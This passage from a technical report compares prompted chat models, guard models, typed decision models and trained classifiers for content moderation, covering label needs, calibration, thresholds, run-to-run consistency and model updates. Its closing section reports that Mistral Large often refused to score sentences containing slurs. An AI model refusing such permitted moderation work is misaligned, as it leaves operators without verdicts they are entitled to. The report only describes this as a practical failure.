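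GMP, the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, contains harder cases. The first part has 1,400 items, which often break several rules at once. By the benchmark's coverage measure, DeepSeek-v3.1 found 86% of the violations in this part, and it rarely flagged the harmless items. On the second part, which has four sets of rules, the model's average F1 score was 0.60. GLM-4.5 did about equally well on both parts.

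More information didn't help much. Web search raised one model's F1 score on the first part by 0.03, with every category weighted equally. Two worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference on the first part and added 0.03 on average on the second. Since these gains were so small, the models' main difficulty seems to have been applying the rules.

GMP also has weaknesses. DeepSeek-v3.1 was one of three language models that labelled the posts, with people stepping in when all three disagreed. This could have inflated DeepSeek-v3.1's score, although GLM-4.5 did just as well and had no part in the labelling. The team also made some items by having a model merge several short texts, so these may not resemble what people post.

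Dong and colleagues didn't test a narrow classifier. Engineers would have had to train a separate one for each of the four sets of rules. An F1 score of 0.60 is poor, but a classifier trained on another platform's rules might do worse.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports results on PluRule, a dataset of paired comments from the same Reddit discussions. In each pair, one comment broke a named rule of its community and the other did not, so a filter that never flags anything is right half the time. GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort and only the comment to judge, was right 55.0% of the time. The best version with more context reached 57.7%.

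In the comment-only version, GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 41% of the violating comments and cleared only 69% of the others. A forum using it would flag almost a third of acceptable comments. Some of those flags may have been reasonable, because a comment counted as acceptable if it obeyed the rule broken by the comment it was paired with, even if it broke another. But a model whose average is this close to the do-nothing score is not ready to enforce community rules alone.

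Past decisions helped more than extra context did, at least for a different kind of model. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a typed decision model. Models of this type, new in September 2026, read a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and return a probability for each answer without writing any text. In six large Reddit communities, Jev was right 52.7% of the time when given only the rules and 65.1% when also given five similar comments that moderators had already judged. The moderators' decisions evidently contained information missing from the written rules.

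### How many labels a classifier needs

An engineer would also use those past decisions to train a classifier. Each batch of labels improves the classifier, and at some point it makes fewer mistakes than the chat model.

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) tested how many labelled examples small models need to match general ones on eight tasks. They fine-tuned two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on increasing numbers of labelled examples and compared them with general models that included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. The small models needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match the general models. The table shows results for four of the tasks, with the general models given instructions but no examples.

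| Task | Labels needed on average | Labels needed after allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions into six types | 30 | 50 |
| Sorting news into four topics | 40 | 60 |
| Judging whether a review is positive or negative | 350 | 900 |
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4,250 | 6,000 |

Small models trained on few labels vary a lot from one run to the next, so the last column gives the point at which a classifier scoring one standard deviation below its average still beats a general model on a fairly lucky run.

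A safety filter probably needs more than the average of 100 labels, because it makes a two-way decision to flag or pass each post, and the two-way tasks needed far more labels than the others. Putting examples in the general model's prompt also raised the crossover, from 350 labels to 9,000 for the reviews. Harmful examples are rare, so they are slow to collect. However, none of the eight tasks involved moderation, and today's chat models are much stronger than the ones in the study.

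A more recent paper, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026), did include hate speech. It used HateXplain, a dataset of posts that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. DeBERTa, another small language model, overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels. The table gives F1 scores averaged equally over the three classes, and the trained models in it used the full training set.

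| Model | F1 on HateXplain |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained | 0.70 |
| A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained | 0.65 |
| Jev, untrained on this task | 0.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained on this task | 0.49 |

Even the word-frequency classifier, a method much older than language models, beat every untrained model by a wide margin. The results were very different for working out what a customer wanted. On one such dataset, DeBERTa never clearly overtook Jev, even with all the training data.

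The likely reason is that people agree on what "cancel my card" means but disagree about where offensive language becomes hateful. Jev and two similar models assigned 44–58% of their total probability to hate speech, but only 31% of the posts had that label. DeBERTa learned in training where these labellers drew the line. That is useful to an operator whose labels reflect its policy, but copying the labellers' mistakes also raises DeBERTa's score. Iqbal and colleagues didn't test a frontier chat model, and a detailed written policy might have narrowed the gap.

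A classifier loses much of this advantage when its training labels come from a different dataset. Mazzoni and Failla compared Jev with Detoxify, a family of toxicity classifiers not trained on the test data. On the offensive and normal posts from HateXplain, Jev had an F1 score of 65.5%, against 57.0% for the best Detoxify model. On a set of tweets, Detoxify was more accurate (81.0% against 74.4%), but the best F1 scores were almost equal. The claim that trained classifiers beat prompted models therefore applies mostly to classifiers trained on data similar to what they will judge.

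Other studies with suitable labels also found fine-tuned models more accurate than prompted ones. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (2025), a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters was 99% accurate on violence and hate, compared with 84.9% for a 70-billion-parameter model given five examples in its prompt. Averaged over all categories, the small model's lead was narrower, at 86% to 83.5%. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on reports of armed conflict and found that the best prompted model was 65.9% accurate and the weakest fine-tuned one 72.9%. The paper adds that examples or reasoning would probably have helped the prompted models. Examples may not help with hate speech, however, since prompts with examples did no better than prompts without them in *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026).

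*Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (Weisser and Lukassen, 2026) cites one exception, a study of calls to a telecom company. GPT-4, given no examples, reached an F1 score of 0.95 at spotting customers who planned to leave, while the company's own fine-tuned classifier scored 0.91. The test set contained only 28 such customers, so one or two calls could account for the difference. The paper's own experiment suggests that operators without labels may not need a chat model, because the six best typed decision models matched the best chat model's F1 score at no more than a fourteenth of its price.

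Guard models that read a policy also let organizations avoid collecting labels for each new rule. *CoPE* presents one with nine billion parameters, which Samidh Chakrabarti and David Willner built at their company, Zentropi, with researchers from Stanford. They trained it on contradictory examples so that it would learn to interpret policies instead of memorizing one. On their own hate speech test, it had an F1 score of 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. That is a good result for a model that can run on a single consumer graphics card, but it needs an independent check because the makers chose the test and sell a product based on this approach.

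### Languages and dialects

Almost all of these results come from English text, so they barely test a chat model's apparent advantage, which is that it already knows many languages while a classifier may need new labels for each one. If every language took 100 to 250 labels, as hate speech did in English, a platform with 50 languages would need 5,000 to 12,500. A large company could afford that, but it may have more trouble finding people who can label text in the smaller languages than paying them.

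General models have trouble with the same languages. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports tests of Jev and two general language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 E4B, on 37 datasets. All three did worse in languages with little training text. This fits gpt-oss-safeguard's weak results in Yoruba and what Meta employees have said about moderation outside English. A chat model may still be the best option in such a language if nobody has the labeled examples to train a classifier, but it will probably make more mistakes than it would in English.

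A filter can work well in English overall and still treat speakers of some dialects unfairly. Mazzoni and Failla cite research showing that toxicity classifiers can give disproportionate scores to posts that are written in certain dialects or mention identity groups. The classifiers learn this bias from their training labels.

A chat model doesn't train on those labels, but it may have learned similar associations from its general training text or from the people who rated its answers. Neither BELLS-O nor GMP compares dialects, so they are not evidence that chat models are fairer. An operator can check by comparing the filter's false-positive rates on harmless posts in the dialect and in standard English. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 3%, the operator would need nearly 800 posts of each kind.

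## Whether the filter's confidence can be trusted

The fifth premise requires an operator to control a filter's remaining mistakes, and to do that the operator needs a score as well as a verdict. If the filter returns only verdicts, the balance between wrongful flags and misses is fixed and may not suit anyone.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six open general models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% but missed 54% of the harmful ones. On a platform with a million posts, 5,000 of them harmful, where one miss is as bad as 20 false flags, having no filter would be as bad as 100,000 false flags. At the error rates in Hu's test, using OLMo would be as bad as about 152,000 false flags, and the other five models would be even worse. Ordinary posts are probably easier to judge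 than benchmark items, so the real totals should be lower. Still, an operator with a usable confidence score could raise the threshold for flagging until the filter was better than no filter.

### The cheapest threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false flag and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the post costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, because it does damage only if the post is harmless. Letting it through costs *p* × C_FN. The two are equal at the threshold

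t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and above it flagging is cheaper. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false flag, the filter should act at 1/21, or 4.8%. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a miss, which could be true of mild swearing, it should act at 80%. The right threshold can also depend on the user, since a missed sexual message does more damage on a site for children, and banks can vary theirs with the size of a payment.

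How confident the filter needs to be also depends on the action. Suppose a missed threat costs $20, a wrongful removal costs $1 and a human review costs 20 cents, the illustrative price used earlier. If reviewers are always right, the operator minimizes expected cost by publishing posts with *p* below 1%, removing those above 80% and sending the rest to reviewers.

All of this assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. If posts scored 2% are actually harmful 10% of the time, a filter with a 4.8% threshold will pass all of them. In 1,000 such posts, it would miss 100 harmful ones, for a loss of 2,000 units, compared with 900 units if it had flagged every post.

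### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An engineer sorts posts into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of posts that turned out to be harmful, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share harmful in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of posts in bin b and N is the total. The table shows an invented filter with ten posts in each bin.

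| Average score | Harmful posts out of 10 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 8 |
| 20% | 3 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 | 20 |
| 98% | 8 | 18 |

The bins are equal in size, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, 11.2%. The filter is overconfident because its high scores are too high and its low scores are too low. Many studies of filters use a variant of ECE that compares the model's confidence in its verdict, whether it blocks or allows the content, with the share of verdicts that were correct.

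A filter can have a low ECE and still be useless. Of the 50 posts in the table, 23 are harmful, so a filter that scored every post 46% would have an ECE of zero but wouldn't help the operator distinguish harmful posts from harmless ones. The Brier score also reflects how well a filter separates the two. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), so lower is better. If every post has its bin's average score, the filter in the table gets 0.208, and the one that scores every post 46% gets 0.248. Replacing each bin's score with its actual percentage of harmful posts would lower the first filter's Brier score only to 0.190, because each bin would still mix harmful and harmless posts.

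The invented filter's percentages are wrong, but it ranks its bins in the right order, so an operator can still rely on it to find the ten most suspicious posts for review. The standard measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one. A filter that guesses has an AUROC of 50%.

A model can be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking its verdicts by how likely they are to be correct. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B had a lower expected calibration error than Gemma-2-9B, 12.7% against 16.8%. But when Hu kept only the most confident half of each model's verdicts, Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Gemma would be a much better choice for deciding what reviewers need to see.

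### Three ways to get a score from a chat model

Unlike a narrow classifier, a chat model doesn't produce a score automatically, so the operator has to find one.

The confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer token, because the model doesn't have to write any extra text. The prompt asks for one of two answers, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and the software reads the probability the model assigned to each and rescales the two to add up to 100%. Some suppliers hide these probabilities. Hu could read them for GPT-4.1-mini but not for the newer GPT-5.4-mini. The probabilities can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma's miss rate on one benchmark rose from 6% to 46%.

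The operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any supplier, but models use very few numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values on a whole dataset of film reviews, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. This leaves the operator very few thresholds to choose from. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of verdicts gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, but getting past 98% required discarding 39.7%, because there was no value in between.

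The third method is to run the model several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. Four runs cost four times as much and allow only five scores, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. A model that makes the same mistake every time will also look completely certain. (How often verdicts change between runs is a problem in its own right.)

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks, none of which was moderation. In the table, "ranking" means the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one.

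| Source of the score | Relative cost | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer token | 1.0 | 28.3% | 62.3% |
| Stated confidence | 1.7 | 23.5% | 66.1% |
| Agreement across four runs | 4.0 | 29.6% | 57.3% |

None of these methods is good. The team got slightly better results from a hybrid that reads the token probabilities of the digits in the model's stated confidence. The hybrid cost no more than asking for the number alone and produced hundreds of distinct scores, but it works only if the supplier reveals token probabilities.

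For all six models Hu tested on moderation, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probability of the answer token, but that probability was better at ranking errors. Agreement across runs was the worst at ranking errors for five of the six. Other studies disagree about which source of confidence is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the sources are compared, even when the answers are identical. A supplier's claim that its model is "well calibrated" therefore means little unless the supplier specifies which confidence score it means. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

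An operator can also train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, and send those cases to people, as in *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026). This requires training a small classifier and collecting labels for it, which the switch to a chat model was meant to avoid.

### Why scores pile up near 0 and 1

A language model's initial training on ordinary text rewards accurate probabilities. The model scores best by giving a probability of 70% to a word that follows 70% of the time. Later training on human preferences rewards answers people like, and reinforcement learning on labels typically rewards a correct verdict equally whether the model gave it a probability of 60% or 99%. Neither method directly rewards moderate probabilities in doubtful cases.

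*Position* (2026) cites two studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether stated confidence or token probabilities suffer more. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models trained on human preferences can be better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained with reinforcement learning are usually worse at stating their confidence. Small models may not give useful scores of either kind. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

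The evidence on reasoning is stronger and comes from safety filters. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B to classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe, with and without writing out its reasoning first. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but when the threshold allowed at most 1% false positives, the model caught 40.0% of harmful items without reasoning and 13.8% with it. In a million posts, 5,000 of them harmful, it would catch 2,000 harmful posts without reasoning and 690 with it, with about the same number of wrongful flags in each case.

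To see why, the team stopped the model after each word of its reasoning and read the score. In one example, a harmless input started at 9% "unsafe" and reached 99% by the end. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, offers an explanation: the reasoning usually contains the conclusion before the model writes its verdict, so the verdict is nearly certain by then. The score then mostly measures whether the verdict matches the reasoning, and it can reach 99% even when the reasoning is bad.

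Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that a guard model that reasons about text and images put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its detection rate.

Operators have some remedies for unreliable confidence scores. Meta's researchers averaged the score over several separate chains of reasoning, which raised the detection rate at 90% precision by about five percentage points on one task. Four runs gave nearly all of the benefit but took about four times as much computation. On another task, they had the model give a first decision, answer specific questions such as whether the post contained a link, and then decide again. This change of prompt raised the detection rate at 90% precision from 5% to 59%, though the result is for a single task. Chegini and colleagues combined the scores from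 the model with and without reasoning and recovered most of the benefits of both.

Reasoning doesn't harm every kind of confidence score. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models stated their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models, though the confidence they stated was rarely below 55%. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, reasoning usually made token probabilities worse but improved the calibration of agreement across runs in all 16 comparisons. However, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that longer reasoning raised expected calibration error in one domain by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. On balance, an operator who wants a chat model to reason first should probably not use the answer token's probability from a single run as the score.

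### Guard models and attempts to repair them

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, one of the first studies to measure how well such models' confidence matches their accuracy. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on requests, from WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, from MD-Judge. Several of the models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, so its confidence scores were far from its actual accuracy even though its verdicts were mostly right.

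The team tried to repair the scores without retraining the models. In temperature scaling, an engineer converts each score to log-odds, divides that by a number called the temperature and converts the result back. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict made at a 50% threshold. It also keeps the posts in the same order, so it can't improve ranking. The engineer needs labelled examples to find the right temperature.

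Contextual calibration needs no labels. The engineer gives the model a blank input, sees how far it leans towards "safe" or "unsafe", and corrects every later score for that lean.

Temperature scaling reduced average ECE on replies for eight of the nine models, by at most 3.3 points, when Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. Contextual calibration reduced average ECE on requests for five of six models, by at most 2.9 points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. It also left seven of the nine models worse calibrated on replies. A third method, which estimates the lean from a batch of unlabelled posts, made all six models worse on requests. The team suspected that the mix of harmful and harmless items in the test sets had skewed its estimates.

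Hu's more recent results for temperature scaling are much better. A single temperature per model cut the ECE of the six general models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Gemma's fell from 16.9% to 3.7% with a temperature of about 6, which turns a score of 99% into 68%. The results are probably better because Hu's labelled examples resembled the material the model had to judge, which was not true in the 2024 study. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the test items, about 700 with labels, and measured ECE on the other half.

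Before any repair, guard models had more reliable confidence scores than general models in Hu's test. Their ECE averaged about 13% on data they were not known to have trained on, compared with 20.5% for the general models. The general models were small and some are two years old, so this is weak evidence about the strongest chat models of late 2026. Among newer guard models, accurate verdicts don't guarantee reliable confidence scores. Qwen3Guard did well in BELLS-O, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found its confidence less reliable than its accuracy would suggest. The best model in that paper had an average ECE of 8.75%.

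Na's filter, ResponseGuard, did better still. It is built from a language model but gives only a probability of harm, so it works like a narrow classifier. Its ECE was 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced that to 1.5%. When it skipped the half of cases where it was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Na built it using a public set of about 123,000 labelled examples.

### Models that read a policy and return a probability

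Typed decision models such as Jev might let an operator use a written policy and still get usable scores. In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla tested whether the confidence scores of Jev and Laya, an open-source model of the same type, could be used to decide which posts need human review. The models also received up to five similar posts with the decisions already made on them. The table shows what would happen if an operator automated only decisions with a confidence of at least 0.8.

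| Test | Model | Accuracy on all decisions | Share automated | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky posts | Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Bluesky posts | Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |
| Offensive tweets | Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| HateXplain | Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Six Reddit communities | Jev | 65.1% | 45.0% | 79.5% |
| Six Reddit communities | Laya | 36.7% | 2.0% | 49.6% |

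Jev's confidence was useful in every test, because its high-confidence decisions were more accurate than the rest. On the Bluesky posts, an operator could have automated almost three quarters of decisions with an error rate below 6%. Laya's confidence was much less useful. Its few high-confidence decisions on the Bluesky posts were slightly less accurate than its average.

Jev was not consistently calibrated. If it had been, decisions with at least 80% confidence would have been right at least 80% of the time. They were right 74.9% of the time on HateXplain and 67.6% of the time across a wider range of Reddit communities. An operator therefore can't assume that a confidence threshold of 0.8 will give the same accuracy on different data.

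The HateXplain results also show that calibration can improve on its own. When Mazzoni and Failla asked Jev for a simple probability that a post was offensive, adding the similar posts reduced its ECE from 33.2% to 20.2% but barely changed its AUROC, which rose from 74.9% to 75.5%. Jev seems to have learned from the examples how often these labellers called a post offensive, without getting much better at telling which posts were. On the tweets, adding examples made Laya's calibration worse, raising its ECE from 7.8% to 34.6%. Without them, Laya was better calibrated than Jev, which had an ECE of 14.9%.

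### Narrow classifiers and a changing base rate

Narrow classifiers are often badly calibrated too. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their tests because the services' scores can't simply be read as probabilities. Mazzoni and Failla ran five versions of the toxicity classifier Detoxify with a threshold of 0.5. Between 76% and 84% of the flagged tweets were offensive, but only about half of the flagged posts in the HateXplain dataset were. Offensive posts were more common in HateXplain than among the tweets, so the base rate doesn't explain the drop.

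A change in the base rate can make any filter's scores wrong, even if the filter was perfectly calibrated in testing. Suppose half of the test posts were harmful and a post scores 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. On live traffic, only 0.5% of posts are harmful, or odds of 1 to 199. If harmful and harmless posts otherwise look the same as before, the correct odds are 4 × 1/199, so the post has about a 2% chance of being harmful. An operator who wants to act on posts with at least a 4.8% chance of being harmful would need to set the score threshold at about 91%.

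Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it pulls scores towards 50% when every score should be lower. The correction is simple if the operator knows the true base rate, but estimating that rate requires labeled posts. Even with a random sample of 10,000 posts, 50 of them harmful, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 0.36% to 0.64%.

Recalibration therefore requires some of the labelling that a written policy was meant to avoid. It needs far fewer labelled items than training a classifier does. Hu used about 700, while many classifiers need tens of thousands. But the Meta paper reports that expert reviewers take a couple of months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week, and that going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months. The operator may have to repeat the work after each rule change or model update, since either can change what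 a given score means.

Low thresholds are especially hard to check. If an operator labels 200 posts that scored close to 4.8% and finds ten harmful ones, the true share could be from about 2.4% to 9%. An operator that can't label more posts can still sort them by score and have reviewers work down the list until they run out of time. The scores then need to rank posts well, but they don't need to be accurate as percentages.

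## Whether the same content gets the same verdict twice

An operator that has chosen a threshold also needs to know whether a post that scores above it today will score above it tomorrow. A narrow classifier running on fixed software gives the same post the same score each time, but Lu and colleagues point out that a prompted model can judge the same post differently under the same prompt, especially if the post is borderline.

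Two runs of a chat model can be equally accurate and still disagree on many posts. Suppose an operator runs the model twice over the same million posts, and each run gets 95% of the verdicts right, which leaves 50,000 mistakes per run. If the runs disagree on 4% of posts, 40,000 posts have a verdict that depends on chance. The runs share 30,000 mistakes, and each makes another 20,000 that the other avoids.

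Stable averages are weak evidence of stable verdicts. Waibl and colleagues ran most of their content moderation filters five times, and the standard deviation of each filter's accuracy was at most 0.74 percentage points. But filters with equal scores can disagree about individual items. Ministral 3B and PolyGuard-Qwen, a guard model, each caught 92.9% of the 1,100 harmful requests, yet each caught about 45 that the other missed.

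*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) measured how often each filter changed its verdict on a request when it received the same request again. Chat models changed 4.0% to 8.6% of their verdicts. The typed decision model Jev changed 1.0% on one task, and neither it nor the guard model Llama Guard 3 changed any on another. Ordinary posts are probably easier to judge than these test requests, so a platform should see a lower rate.

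### Random sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "unsafe" a probability of 70% for a post will flag that post in about 70% of runs. If the filter judges each copy separately, someone who submits the post three times has a 66% chance of getting it through at least once.

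Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, at no extra cost. Some suppliers don't allow it, and Waibl and colleagues had to run the GPT-5 models at the supplier's default temperature. An operator can then take a majority vote over several runs. The table shows how much five runs help, though they cost five times as much as one.

| Chance that one run flags the post | Two single runs disagree | Two five-run votes disagree |
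|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 2% |
| 70% | 42% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting works well for posts the model is fairly sure about but doesn't help when it is evenly split. The verdicts that change between runs tend to be borderline. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested AI models on grading written answers. On one dataset, Jev changed 2.9% of its verdicts at least once over five passes, and its average probability in each of those cases was between 40% and 60%.

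An operator can store the first verdict and reuse it for exact copies. This takes almost no computation and stops people from resubmitting a post until it passes, but it also repeats any mistake until someone clears the stored verdict.

### Rounding errors on shared servers

Verdicts can vary even at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

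A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The lab gave a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

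A filter that answers in one word is much less exposed to this variation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's token choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Between 0.2% and 1% of choices changed, depending on the number format. In the format with the lower rate, every change was between two nearly tied tokens, with a gap no wider than about 51% to 49% if no other token was likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly found that the variation matters for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible close to 0 or 1.

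A model that reasons first makes hundreds of such choices, and changing one can change the text that follows. On maths problems, 53.8% of the answers in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test differed somewhere between the two conditions. Many answers with different wording will reach the same verdict, but a filter that reasons is probably less repeatable than one that doesn't.

An operator can remove this variation by running the model on its own servers with software that always adds numbers in the same order. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, that raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. If cost rises in line with time, that slowdown would raise the cost of a million decisions, at $0.0005 each, from $500 to $670. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty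 also eliminated the changes in their test by using more precise numbers, which took roughly twice the memory and computation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't remove this variation because the seed controls only the sampling.

Tests can easily miss the effects of batching. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no effect with texts of 512 tokens, but with texts of 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, rounding shifted the gap between the top two tokens at more than half of the steps. An operator should therefore test with posts of many lengths, on a server as busy as the one used in production.

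### Small changes to the prompt

Every word of the prompt affects the probabilities, even words that don't change the rule, and the effect is largest for borderline cases. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) put neutral wording around the same question and counted how often a model's label changed.

| Model | Borderline cases | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% |

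The models were judging things an automatic checker can verify, so the exact rates may not apply to moderation. But Kath and colleagues cite a similar finding on abuse, in which a model could call the same implicitly abusive sentence harmful or neutral depending on the prompt template. The letters used to label the answers can also affect the result, as they did for Gemma in Hu's test.

Majumdar and colleagues found that verdicts on Bluesky posts were more stable. When they varied how much of the policy the prompt contained, 95–96% of verdicts stayed the same. Across a million posts, though, such prompt edits would still change 40,000 to 50,000 verdicts without any change to the platform's policy.

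The remedy is to treat the prompt like software by freezing its text and running a regression test before releasing any edit, comparing old and new verdicts on a fixed set of posts. Neumann and colleagues also recommend checking how sensitive the verdicts are to the prompt's wording. Running 10,000 posts through the model would cost $5 at the price used earlier. If 4% of verdicts changed, having a reviewer check those 400 posts would cost $80 at 20 cents each. The verdicts have to be compared post by post, because an edit that fixes 200 verdicts and breaks 200 others leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

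### Updates and retirements

A supplier can change a hosted model without the operator doing anything. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of generated code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A filter whose software expects a bare "safe" or "unsafe" could fail in the same way after an update.

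Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. Detection rates on harmful requests changed by no more than two percentage points for 17 of 22 systems, and changes to the test software explained most of the larger shifts. But GPT-5.2's rate fell by 4.3 points and GPT-5-nano's by 3.0, for reasons the team couldn't identify. On a platform with 5,000 harmful posts, a 4.3-point drop would mean 215 more misses. Many suppliers offer fixed versions of their models, but the team warns that the software running a model can still change under the same version name.

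Providers also retire fixed versions. The team couldn't repeat its test of Grok 4.1 Fast because xAI had withdrawn the model from its service. An operator can avoid this by downloading a model with open weights and running it indefinitely, but the operator then has to maintain the servers and gets no improvements without switching models. With a hosted model, the operator can run the regression test every day, but this will reveal a change only after it has happened.

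### Different models with the same rule

When a model is retired, the operator has to switch to another, which may give the same content a different verdict. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems: four chat models, two moderation services and Perspective. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 with Perspective to 0.94 with Mistral's moderation service.

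That range exaggerates the disagreement, because the systems use different scales. OpenAI's moderation service appeared to flag sentences above 0.40 and Mistral's above 0.63. Sentences that praised a group but named it with a slur are clearer evidence of disagreement. When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences at 0.86 or more and OpenAI's service scored them at 0.14 or less, a gap too large for any reasonable choice of thresholds to explain. But the prompt deliberately left out any definition of hate speech, so the experiment compares the models' default standards and can't show how much a written rule would reduce the disagreement.

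Majumdar and colleagues did supply a rule. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on other posts. Qwen often labelled as safe the posts that Gemma labelled rude. When asked for reasons, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen cited the exceptions. A policy team could settle some of these cases by stating whether the definition or the exceptions take priority.

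The same policy can still produce very different workloads depending on the model. The precision and detection rates reported by Majumdar and colleagues imply that GPT-5.6 flagged about 50 of the 1,000 random posts and Gemini 3.5 about 33. If those rates held for a million posts, switching from Gemini to GPT would add about 17,000 flags, or $3,400 of review at 20 cents each. Before switching, an operator can run both models for a few weeks and have people judge the posts where the models disagree. This adds the cost of a second model and the reviewers' time.

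### Refusals and unreadable replies

A narrow classifier always returns a number if its software is working. A chat model writes text, so it may refuse to discuss an offensive post, reach its output limit before giving a verdict, or reply in a format the software can't read. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs, which a hate speech filter has to judge.

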